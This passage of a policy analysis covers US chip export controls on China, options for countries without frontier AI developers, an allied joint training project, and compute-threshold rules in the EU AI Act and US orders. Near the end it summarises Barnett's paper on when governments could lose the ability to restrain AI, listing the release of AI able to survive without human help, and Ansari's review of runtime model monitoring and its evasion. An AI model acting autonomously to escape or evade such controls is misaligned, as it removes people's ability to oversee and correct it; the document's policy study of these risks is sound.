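By contrast, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that strict chip controls made sense if delaying China by a few years would let the US reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage. By February 2026, in its account, scaling had "hit a wall" and the leading models had become hard to tell apart. Controls would then mainly shut American chipmakers out of their largest foreign market and leave it to Chinese rivals.

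The claim of a plateau has not held up, since the best score on the Epoch index kept rising after February. The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from Sullivan and Feldman's framework, which Brookings cites. The framework's World Five has no superintelligence, yet controls remain useful there because copying is hard. The case for loosening controls depends at least as much on how easily China can catch up.

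The article has better evidence on that question. Chinese companies built strong models despite the controls, including Zhipu's GLM-5, which reportedly relied entirely on Chinese chips. The cost to American suppliers is less clear while chips are scarce. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said new restrictions would not reduce the company's total revenue because it had a backlog of orders. Nvidia would lose revenue if demand weakened and it needed Chinese customers.

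About two months after OpenAI released its first o1 model, the newsletter Interconnected argued that if larger training runs bring less improvement, the best chips give less of an advantage and chip controls gradually lose their effect. Competition would then shift to applications, where Chinese companies might have a small advantage because of their experience with mobile products.

Diminishing returns weaken chip controls only if the same multiple of compute starts to produce a smaller gain in capability. By the capability-gap formula, an 11-fold compute advantage gives a lead of about 16 points on the Epoch index. If the same multiple of compute produced half the gain, the lead would fall to about eight points. But if each equal step in capability keeps requiring the same large multiple of compute, the lead stays at about 16 points, no matter how much compute the next step takes.

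Interconnected also expected the move towards reasoning to make the most powerful training chips less important. But running models for many users also takes many chips. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it couldn't meet demand. China's chip shortage may therefore limit the use of its models more than their quality. The evidence is mixed, since media reports also suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle, many of them in badly run data centres.

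### Why the length of the contest matters

Chip controls that delay China by three years could be decisive if the most important AI advances arrive within those years. If the advances take 15 years, China has time to build the industry that the controls were meant to deny it. The longer timeline becomes more likely as AI gets harder to develop, unless developers keep increasing their spending fast enough to maintain the pace of progress.

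Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April 2026 that chip controls had slowed Chinese AI but might speed up China's chip industry in the longer run. Chan (2026) reports that Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Nvidia had at least 90% of that market before 2023. Controls on finished chips helped Chinese producers by keeping out their strongest competitor.

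Controls on chipmaking machines, by contrast, restrict those same producers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print tiny circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was going to buy its first one in 2019, but the Netherlands blocked the sale under American pressure. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC could otherwise have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. In a long contest, restrictions on machines may therefore matter more than restrictions on chips.

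Chinese companies have found partial substitutes. They use older machines to print a circuit in several passes, which raises costs and spoils more chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away. Chinese manufacturers aim to raise annual production of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) within one or two years.

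Harithas expects China's position to worsen over time. Its laboratories can assemble a competitive cluster today from smuggled, older and domestic chips, but he thinks a single frontier model could require millions of chips by 2030. Chan expects Chinese chipmakers to sustain AI progress despite the controls. Much depends on whether their output grows faster than the number of chips needed to train a frontier model.

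China's planned increase in chip production amounts to growth of between 2.2-fold and fivefold a year. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so China would fall further behind or barely keep up, leaving aside any improvement in its chips. If rising costs cut the growth of frontier compute to twofold a year, even the lower Chinese rate would slowly close the gap. A slowdown could therefore favour China in a long contest, provided it can keep increasing production after the planned increase.

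### Rules and shipments in late 2026

The US both loosened and tightened its chip export policy during 2026. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing, case by case, licences to export Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is a powerful chip but not Nvidia's newest. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to customers in the US, a third party had to test the chips, and chips passing through the US faced a 25% tariff.

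Few chips reached China at first. Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026) reports that licensed H200s brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. In the next quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

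China had also been delaying imports of the chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express. Beijing restricts imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Selling to China has therefore not stopped its drive for self-sufficiency, which weakens the argument that sales would keep it dependent on American technology. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* makes the same objection, noting that China already relied on American chips while investing heavily in its own.

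Until November, Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres outside China. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia. On 16 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to restrict the practice.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this limit is equivalent to about 750 H200s. That is less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster, so the rule should cover any large training run. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting the work between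 them.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will review applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many they approve.

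The offshore route may have been much larger than direct sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China would have come to about $10 billion a year at the October quarter's rate. The comparison is rough because the forecast also covers chips for non-Chinese customers.

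If Chinese models fall further behind during 2027, the rule may be one reason, but companies can still use the chips they have and the models they have trained. Policy could also change again. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, while GZERO Media expects Congress to add more controls to the annual defence bill. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

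A delay of two or three years in chip technology would hurt China less than it might seem. At the current rate of improvement, chips that far behind provide roughly a third to a half as much computing per dollar. If China could buy as many as it wanted, it could make up much of the difference by spending more. Limiting the number of chips it can buy would therefore restrict it more than limiting their quality.

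### China's strategy

Accounts differ on whether China is racing for the frontier. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building artificial general intelligence, but Chan argues that the government and most of the industry instead prioritize efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in factories, vehicles and robots.

Chinese laboratories have worked hard to make AI more efficient, partly because they have less to spend. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The Chinese laboratories' methods include activating only some of a model's parameters for each word and storing numbers with fewer digits to save memory. American companies use such methods too, but Chan considers them more central to Chinese research.

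Open weights help Chinese models spread. They have overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, and developers in many countries adapt them because they are cheap. For physical uses of AI, China can draw on its factories and its suppliers of batteries, sensors and electronics. The Chinese company Unitree produced over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

The chips held in Hong Kong support Chan's account. They were enough for six clusters the size of xAI's in Memphis, and a government that believed superintelligence was close would have a strong reason to let them in. But Beijing may also have had security concerns or been using the chips in trade negotiations, so holding them doesn't show that it has given up on the frontier.

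China's choice also depends on American policy. Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency partly to shortages of chips and capital, so American chip controls may have pushed it towards the "not racing" answer in Sullivan and Feldman's framework. An American breakthrough could push it back towards racing. The US therefore can't treat China's strategy as fixed when choosing its own.

As AI becomes harder to improve, China's focus on adoption becomes more attractive. If the next improvement costs several times as much as the last, a country may benefit more from spending the same money on getting hospitals and factories to use existing models. Even Anthropic, which considers model quality most important, accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Chan recommends keeping selective controls but putting most of the effort into America's own AI development and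 its benefits for Americans.

### Countries without a frontier developer

The US and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, so most countries rely on foreign models and can lose access to them suddenly. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to Fable returned on 1 July.

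Building a frontier model at home would avoid this dependence, but few countries can afford it. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, the UK's leading public AI supercomputer, uses about 5 megawatts. Even the richest programmes depend on foreign technology. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put $148 billion into AI since early 2024, yet it relies on American chips, and to get them it accepted limits on its cooperation with China.

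Segal warns that such countries may never catch up if models keep requiring enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital, and if AI speeds up its own development. This warning applies to the most advanced models. A country can still obtain many useful but less advanced systems as they get cheaper.

| Option | What the country gets | Likely cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access | The best available models | The supplier's price, and perhaps political concessions | The supplier or its government can withdraw access |
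| Pool resources | A share of a larger computing centre | Billions of dollars, divided among members | Members must agree on control and keep paying more |
| Run open-weight models at home | Models that nobody abroad can switch off | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Future models may not be open |
| Specialise | Models for local languages, or a strong position in one part of the industry | A few million dollars for each adapted model | Continued dependence for everything else |

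**Buying access** is the only option that gives a country the newest capabilities without building them. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends using at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and negotiating access between governments. An agreement could require advance consultation and exempt allies from sudden restrictions. But rising costs could leave fewer suppliers, which would weaken a country's bargaining power.

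Promises of access may not be enough to keep other countries from building their own AI. For years the US reserved the right to deny others GPS in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with the US. Rivals such as China also built their own systems. AI is harder to duplicate than satellite navigation because a country that builds one competitive model must soon pay for the next.

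Pooling budgets helps countries pay for a first frontier training run more than for later ones. Suppose ten countries can each afford a tenth of a run. Together they can pay for one now, but if training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year and their budgets stay fixed, pooling extends the time each country can take part in frontier training by less than two years compared with paying alone. If costs only doubled each year, it would add about three years.

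The European Union plans four or five centres with around 100,000 chips each, while xAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000. The EU centres could still run models for governments and businesses, train specialised systems and give researchers access to chips. Pooling therefore looks more useful for these purposes than for securing a permanent place at the frontier.

**Open-weight models** are a country's best protection against a sudden loss of access, but only if it has stored the weights and has the chips to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3. A country that uses an open-weight model through a foreign cloud company can still lose the service. In July 2026 the US was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. These restrictions could also affect American companies that host the models for customers abroad.

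The loss of quality from using an open-weight model depends on the task. On AISI's 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. A government could use Kimi K3 to sort security alerts or review code, but might be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a stronger system. If AI becomes harder to develop, open-weight models would be a better substitute as long as they stayed a fixed time behind the frontier, but a worse one if their developers could no longer afford to train or publish them.

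A country that **specialises** accepts dependence on others for general-purpose models. India supports models trained on Indian languages, and Kenya offers geothermal power for data centres. A country can also gain influence by supplying something the leaders need, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines and Taiwan does with TSMC's chips. Few countries have anything comparable, and building such an industry may take longer than building a data centre.

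These options work best together. A country might buy the best models for everyday use, keep an open-weight model ready for essential services, and pay for its own experts to test both. *Sovereign by necessity?* also argues that basic security, such as installing software updates and protecting passwords, probably gives a poor country more protection for its money than training a model would.

### A joint project among allies

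Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the US, its allies and leading companies go further than shared computing centres and form a partnership to train frontier models together in secure facilities. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, increase investment if that worked, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. Access to advanced chips would give governments and companies a reason to join.

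The proposal depends on the cost of development continuing to rise. Belfield assumes that more compute will keep improving models and describes a possible training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030. That run would take tens of millions of chips, about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and states could pay for it alone, but a partnership would let allies share the cost and have a say in the result.

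Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, more secure and less hostile than one run by a large company or a single country. He includes agreements with adversaries as the final stage. Members would save money by training one model instead of several similar ones, and they might feel less pressure to rush. He acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if scaling stopped working or developers found far more efficient methods.

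The main objection is that the partnership would concentrate power. Once it had absorbed the other projects, customers would have no other supplier and researchers would have fewer places to try a different approach. A mistake or abuse by its leaders would affect every member. Sullivan and Feldman raise a similar concern about World Two, where an American monopoly on the most powerful AI would make other countries doubt that the United States would use it responsibly.

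Allies would also need protection from the US. In June 2026 it cut off foreign users without first exempting allies, and it could likewise cut off allies' access to a project on its own territory. Members would be better protected if the partnership kept facilities and copies of the weights in several countries and required members' consent for any restriction on access. But each extra copy would be another target for thieves, so sharing control this way would make the project harder to guard.

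The partnership makes more sense if advances are both very expensive and hard to copy. If rivals could reproduce its model within months, members would give up competition at home for a short lead abroad. Sullivan and Feldman make this point about a single national champion in a world where copying is easy.

So far, private companies have been able to pay. Segal reports that US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Governments would have to spend far more to become equal partners, or rely on companies that have little financial reason to give up control. They would have more bargaining power if the next training run cost more than investors were willing to risk.

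## Legal analysis of rules that assume a few large developers

Private companies build almost all frontier models, so governments influence them mainly through legal rules. Since 2023, the best-known rules have covered models based on their training compute. This works while the most capable models come from a few enormous training runs, but less well if developers find other ways to reach the same capability or if dozens of companies can afford a run that once only the leaders could.

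### Why regulators chose scale

Regulators want to know about a dangerous model before it exists, when nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. Compute helps because developers have to plan and book it in advance. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that compute became a reasonable stand-in for capability because people can measure it, detect its use and deny others access to it, and because the chips come from very few suppliers.

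The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a simple way to measure it:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

The guidelines rate Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second and assume that it achieves half that speed in practice. At half that speed, 2,000 chips need nearly four months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a developer is very unlikely to do that by accident.

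Caputo adds two administrative advantages. Officials can use scaling laws to predict roughly what a planned training run will produce. Because only large companies can pay for such runs, regulators can also concentrate on a few firms that can afford to comply, and leave ordinary users alone.

The second advantage is fading in Europe. If a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $500 million, a run at the EU's main threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $10 million, which many companies can afford.

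### How the EU decides which models to cover

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's indicative test, a model belongs to the lower level if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained only to transcribe speech doesn't qualify, even if its training took ten times that amount, because it does one narrow job. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

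The higher level is for models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act's *Article 51* provides two routes into it:

- The model has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes this if cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

A model can therefore fall under the stricter rules without crossing the compute threshold, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. Its developer must then test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the basic duties, but they lose that exemption if their model falls under the stricter rules.

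A developer has to estimate its compute before the large pretraining run starts. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and comply with the rules in the meantime. Citing safeguards doesn't help its argument, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

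These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Omnibus, a law that took effect in July 2026, postponed many of the AI Act's other rules, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that it left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

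The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3% would be about $2 billion. For Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, the €15 million maximum would be well over a tenth of that. The penalty could therefore hurt a small developer near the frontier more than a leading one.

### The American threshold and tests of company size

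In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a higher threshold, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It also covered data centres able to perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so neither threshold applies as of December 2026.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares these two regimes with the UK's, which uses guidance instead of statute. Of the three, only the EU's threshold has legal force. China regulates more by the kind of system than by its size. It has kept a registry of algorithms since 2021, and a draft law from Chinese academics would require government permission for listed kinds of model. Caputo thinks China may cope best with a large number of frontier developers, because its officials are used to monitoring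 many companies.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also consider the developer's size. A size test can exempt a university or start-up whose model crosses a compute threshold. A law that covered only developers with annual revenue above $500 million would apply to Anthropic, which passed that level long ago. It would not apply to Z.ai, whose revenue has doubled every year, until 2028, even though Z.ai's best model was only about seven months behind the leader in June 2026.

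Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can build, because a new laboratory may have billions of dollars from investors but no customers yet. Legislators could use spending on compute instead, which would cover that laboratory but require it to disclose more about its finances.

### What developers have to count

Which models a compute threshold covers depends on what compute is counted. The European Commission's guidelines count the pretraining run, any later training by the same developer, and inference compute used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Before the guidelines appeared, Caputo worried that the law might not cover such methods without a strained reading.

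Compute used for experiments doesn't count toward the threshold if the experiments improve the model only through what researchers learn from them. Compute used to train a teacher model for distillation doesn't count either, so a follower could come close to the frontier while staying below the threshold.

Suppose the follower trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The guidelines allow developers to estimate six operations per parameter for each token, which gives 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The follower also obtains 100 billion tokens of output from a leader's model with a trillion parameters. Generating those tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and training on them takes another 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The total is still about 7% below the threshold, even if the leader used 50 times the threshold to train its model. The Commission could designate the follower's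 model, but would have to identify it first.

The calculation is also approximate. Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, so the true total in this example could be as high as 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The rules are looser still for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. That protects a business that adapts a model to its own documents. But for an original trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a third is about 17 times the systemic-risk threshold. Other companies can do more further training without taking on these duties as frontier runs grow. The guidelines don't bind the EU's courts, which could read the law differently.

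### What each rule would catch

In one version of the scenario, a few developers keep spending more. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year from 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025, it will reach about 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 2028. A company with a thousandth of the leaders' compute would then be nearly three years behind them at the recent pace of progress. But its training run would still be six times the EU threshold, so the law would presume that its model was one of the most advanced in the world. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would not cover that model.

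The EU seems to be heading for this problem. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold in Article 51 was still 10<sup>25</sup> in September.

In the other version, the frontier stops rising and other developers catch up. Suppose the best possible model initially takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. A newcomer could train an equivalent model with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after about a year and a half, and with less than 10<sup>25</sup> after about three and a half years, when neither threshold would cover the newcomer's model.

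| Trigger | A few developers spend ever more | Many developers reach a fixed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Catches the leaders, but also models years behind them | Starts to miss equivalent models after about 3.5 years |
| More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Catches the leaders and fewer of the others | Starts to miss equivalent models after about 1.5 years |
| Revenue above $500 million | Catches the leaders, but also large firms with weak models unless the law adds another test | Misses small companies with frontier models |
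| Official assessment of capability | Needs only a few assessments | Can cover every developer, but only if officials find and test many models |

A single training-compute threshold can cover models it should exempt and miss models it should cover. As chips get cheaper, more models far behind the frontier exceed the threshold. As algorithms improve, the models just below it become more capable. A regulator focused on the frontier would therefore raise the threshold over time, while one focused on a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, would lower it.

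Under the AI Act, the European Commission must update the threshold to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware, so that it reflects "the state of the art". The law also ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level. On that reading, the natural update is to raise the threshold. But a model that could help a terrorist in 2026 will be no safer in 2029, when it is no longer among the most advanced. If AI keeps improving, a purely relative test could exempt models from the stricter rules just as more people can afford to build them.

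Models that developers keep for their own use create another gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service, but a model used only for its developer's own AI research is harder to classify. Ansari cites legal research finding that the Act covers most AI systems that companies use internally, but that nobody has worked out how its duties should apply to them in practice. This uncertainty matters most if a few leading developers keep their best models private for months.

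### Capability without a larger training run

None of these thresholds counts the inference compute that a customer or developer uses after training. Ord's rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* is that ten times as much inference is worth about five times as much pretraining, so extra inference could let a model below a threshold match one above it.

A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, would perform like a model at the threshold if it used about 27 times the usual inference compute. With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, it would perform like one trained with more than 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but its official training compute would not change in either case.

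The rule is a rough average. The gains from extra inference often level off, but developers have kept raising the limit. OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how each person used the model, so the same weights could be exempt in one office and regulated in another. Ord considers a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He thinks this would make the law more complicated and its boundaries less clear. It could also cover a great many models, since reasoning training has become common and a run of that size costs only about $1 million.

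Ansari looks instead at 20 ways to monitor and control models while they run, and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs its own models and wants to evade control. The ratings are Ansari's own, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed on five. The ratings also assume that a commercial provider runs the model, so they don't apply to open-weight models run on private machines.

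Regulators could require cloud companies to verify their customers, as banks do. Verification is fairly easy when the customer is a developer that books thousands of chips for months. It is much harder for inference, where software may send millions of small requests from many accounts. Checking what those requests contain would also intrude on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run.

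### Caputo's three responses

Caputo suggests that if pretraining no longer determines which models matter, regulators could demand more transparency, find other scarce inputs to regulate, or build up their own expertise.

For transparency, Caputo would keep watching the likely leaders but stop trying to follow every company. There are probably fewer routes to better AI than developers trying them, so officials could follow each route, such as reinforcement learning, and treat similar models as a group. This would save a lot of work when many developers are at the frontier. It would fail if a small, unexpected model turned out to be dangerous, and Caputo acknowledges that regulators would then have little choice but to monitor more widely.

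Data is the most plausible new bottleneck for specialised dangers. Rules could require developers to report training on sensitive biological data, or a public body could hold such data and give only approved researchers access. Caputo doubts that data could replace compute as a general trigger for regulation, because developers can increasingly generate their own data. He is even more sceptical about restricting algorithms. Governments kept some nuclear research secret, but AI methods spread within months, and officials would struggle to know which ideas to classify.

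Caputo also considers asking cloud companies to report any customer whose inference compute exceeds the compute used to train the model. That limit would be very high. For the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier, an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. Even if each answer used 10,000 times as much compute, a customer could ask about 4.5 million questions before the cloud company had to report them. Such a rule would identify large businesses more reliably than a person with one dangerous question. Caputo acknowledges that harmful uses may not need an extraordinary amount of compute.

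His warning about bottlenecks applies to all these ideas. If regulators create a scarcity, or preserve one that would otherwise disappear, they hold back useful development and protect the companies that already have what is scarce. Those companies then have a reason to lobby to keep the rule. A licence to use certain data, for example, would be worth more to its holders if nobody else could get one.

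Greater expertise in government has fewer such side effects, and it is useful however many frontier developers there are. Caputo suggests cheap automated tests, which the state could offer free to smaller companies. Those that passed would get a safety certificate to show customers and insurers. He warns that a government able to monitor AI in detail could also abuse that power. Even so, expertise looks like the safest of his proposals to start with, because officials need it to judge whether the others are working.

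### When governments could lose the ability to intervene

Better thresholds would help little if governments could no longer enforce them. In *The Closing Window*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Barnett (2026) asks what would prevent governments from restraining AI if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

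The paper starts from a possible international regime in which states would ban training above a set amount of compute and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, restrict research that would make the threshold less effective, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

Barnett concentrates on training because it is much easier to control than the use of trained models. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove it has deleted every copy, since the weights of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte.

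He identifies 15 developments that could make such a regime harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could undo each one.

| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods, including inference scaling; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can survive without human help |
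| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training spread across many small sites; failure of research restrictions; dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Evasion of chip monitoring; company influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

How fast algorithms improve matters most for a compute threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today would need 10<sup>25</sup> after about four years. At the higher rate, the same drop would take about 13 months.

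Rising difficulty could lengthen or shorten the period in which governments can effectively regulate AI through rules that assume a few large developers. If every advance requires a larger training run, governments can monitor a small number of sites. If high costs push developers towards more efficient algorithms, inference scaling or training across many small sites, these rules will become less effective sooner. A spending boom also spreads chips around the world and gives investors and workers more to lose from a halt in AI development.

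Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can tell in advance when the point of no return will come. He recommends that they track chips, develop ways to monitor them, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and talk to China. The argument for acting early is strongest for measures that cost little and are easy to undo, such as reporting. Uncertainty about timing doesn't by itself justify an expensive measure.

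Two of his proposals would considerably affect competition. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent from large cloud companies instead, and he would keep chip production in few hands because a narrow supply chain is easier to monitor. Both would preserve the kind of bottleneck that worries Caputo. Tracking the location of chips would give governments some of the same benefit without deciding who may own them.

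### Mergers, cloud companies and public computing

Competition law matters more when fixed costs rise, because developers can save money by merging. The earlier model of firm entry shows the difficulty. Suppose demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the market size, V, is 100, and each developer pays 4 to build its model.

| | Three developers | Two developers |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to customers, after paying | 28.1 | 22.2 |
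| Developers' profits before fixed costs | 18.8 | 22.2 |
| Fixed costs | 12 | 8 |
| Total benefit | 34.9 | 36.4 |

The merger raises the total benefit because the industry pays for one fewer model, but customers lose about a fifth of their benefit. A competition authority that puts customers first would block it unless the merged company passed on enough of the saving to them. If each model cost 7 instead of 4, three developers could not all survive, because each would earn only about 6.3 to cover that cost. Blocking the merger would then preserve competition only if someone else bought the weakest company or its fixed cost fell.

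This model leaves out the chance that a third developer will discover something the other two miss. That chance is worth more if progress depends on unpredictable research than if all three are paying for nearly identical training runs.

Cloud companies can help a developer pay for a larger training run without acquiring the developer. They invest money and supply chips, and much of the money may return to them as payment for computing. Such a partnership can keep an extra competitor in the market. It can also give the cloud company influence over a developer whose models compete with its own, and make it expensive for the developer to switch to another cloud provider.

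Safety rules could strengthen this position. Ansari describes proposals to use compute providers as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers of AI regulation. A provider with those duties would learn when a customer planned a large run and how much compute it needed. That knowledge would be commercially valuable if the provider also built or funded a rival model. Regulators could require the provider to keep its compliance staff separate from its AI business, or they could have customers report directly to a public body.

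Public computing centres offer researchers and small companies another source of chips. By the formula in the EU guidelines, a centre with 100,000 H100 chips could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in about four months and complete a run at the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in a little over two days. The effect on competition would depend on whether small companies could use the centre for commercial products and on how officials divided computing time among users.

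### Could rivals agree to slow down?

After the pauses of 2026, some developers wanted the whole industry to move more slowly. A company can normally pause its own training without breaking competition law. But US and EU law both restrict agreements that reduce competition, which could include an agreement between rivals to delay better products.

Rising costs make it hard to judge why companies agree to limit the size of their training runs. If a training run costs $500 million this year and the next would cost 3.5 times as much, an agreement to repeat this year's size saves each company $1.25 billion, whether or not the delay makes anyone safer. Outsiders could not tell from the agreement whether the companies feared an accident or wanted to spend less on competing.

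Developers take less legal risk when they share a newly discovered security flaw, agree on a test for dangerous biological knowledge or report incidents to a common body, because none of this requires them to discuss prices, customers or release dates. A joint limit on training is harder to defend. EU law can permit a restrictive agreement if it brings real benefits, gives customers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Developers would have a better case if the limit applied only until they had solved a named safety problem and outside experts decided when they had solved it.

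The developers would have a weaker case if their agreement kept newcomers out. A limit on the size of models that members may train might seem cautious, but it would also protect today's leaders from a rival with more money to spend on training. In a market with many developers, the limit might achieve nothing, because a developer outside the agreement could keep training larger models.

Governments can avoid much of the problem by setting the limit themselves. Companies would then follow a public rule that courts and legislators can review, and competitors that had not joined any agreement would have to follow it too. Barnett's regime takes this form. A government limit is harder to arrange than a private deal, and an international one requires inspections that neither the US nor China is likely to accept soon.

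### Easier to oversee, or harder to resist

Supervision is simpler when there are few developers, because officials can know every company, test every leading model and place inspectors in the main laboratories. Caputo fears that a public testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could be overwhelmed if many more companies reached the frontier.

But a few very rich companies can also pressure their regulators. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps use their own systems to sway public opinion. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* points out that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions to win concessions. Such a threat is stronger when there are only two suppliers, both of which hospitals, banks and ministries depend on.

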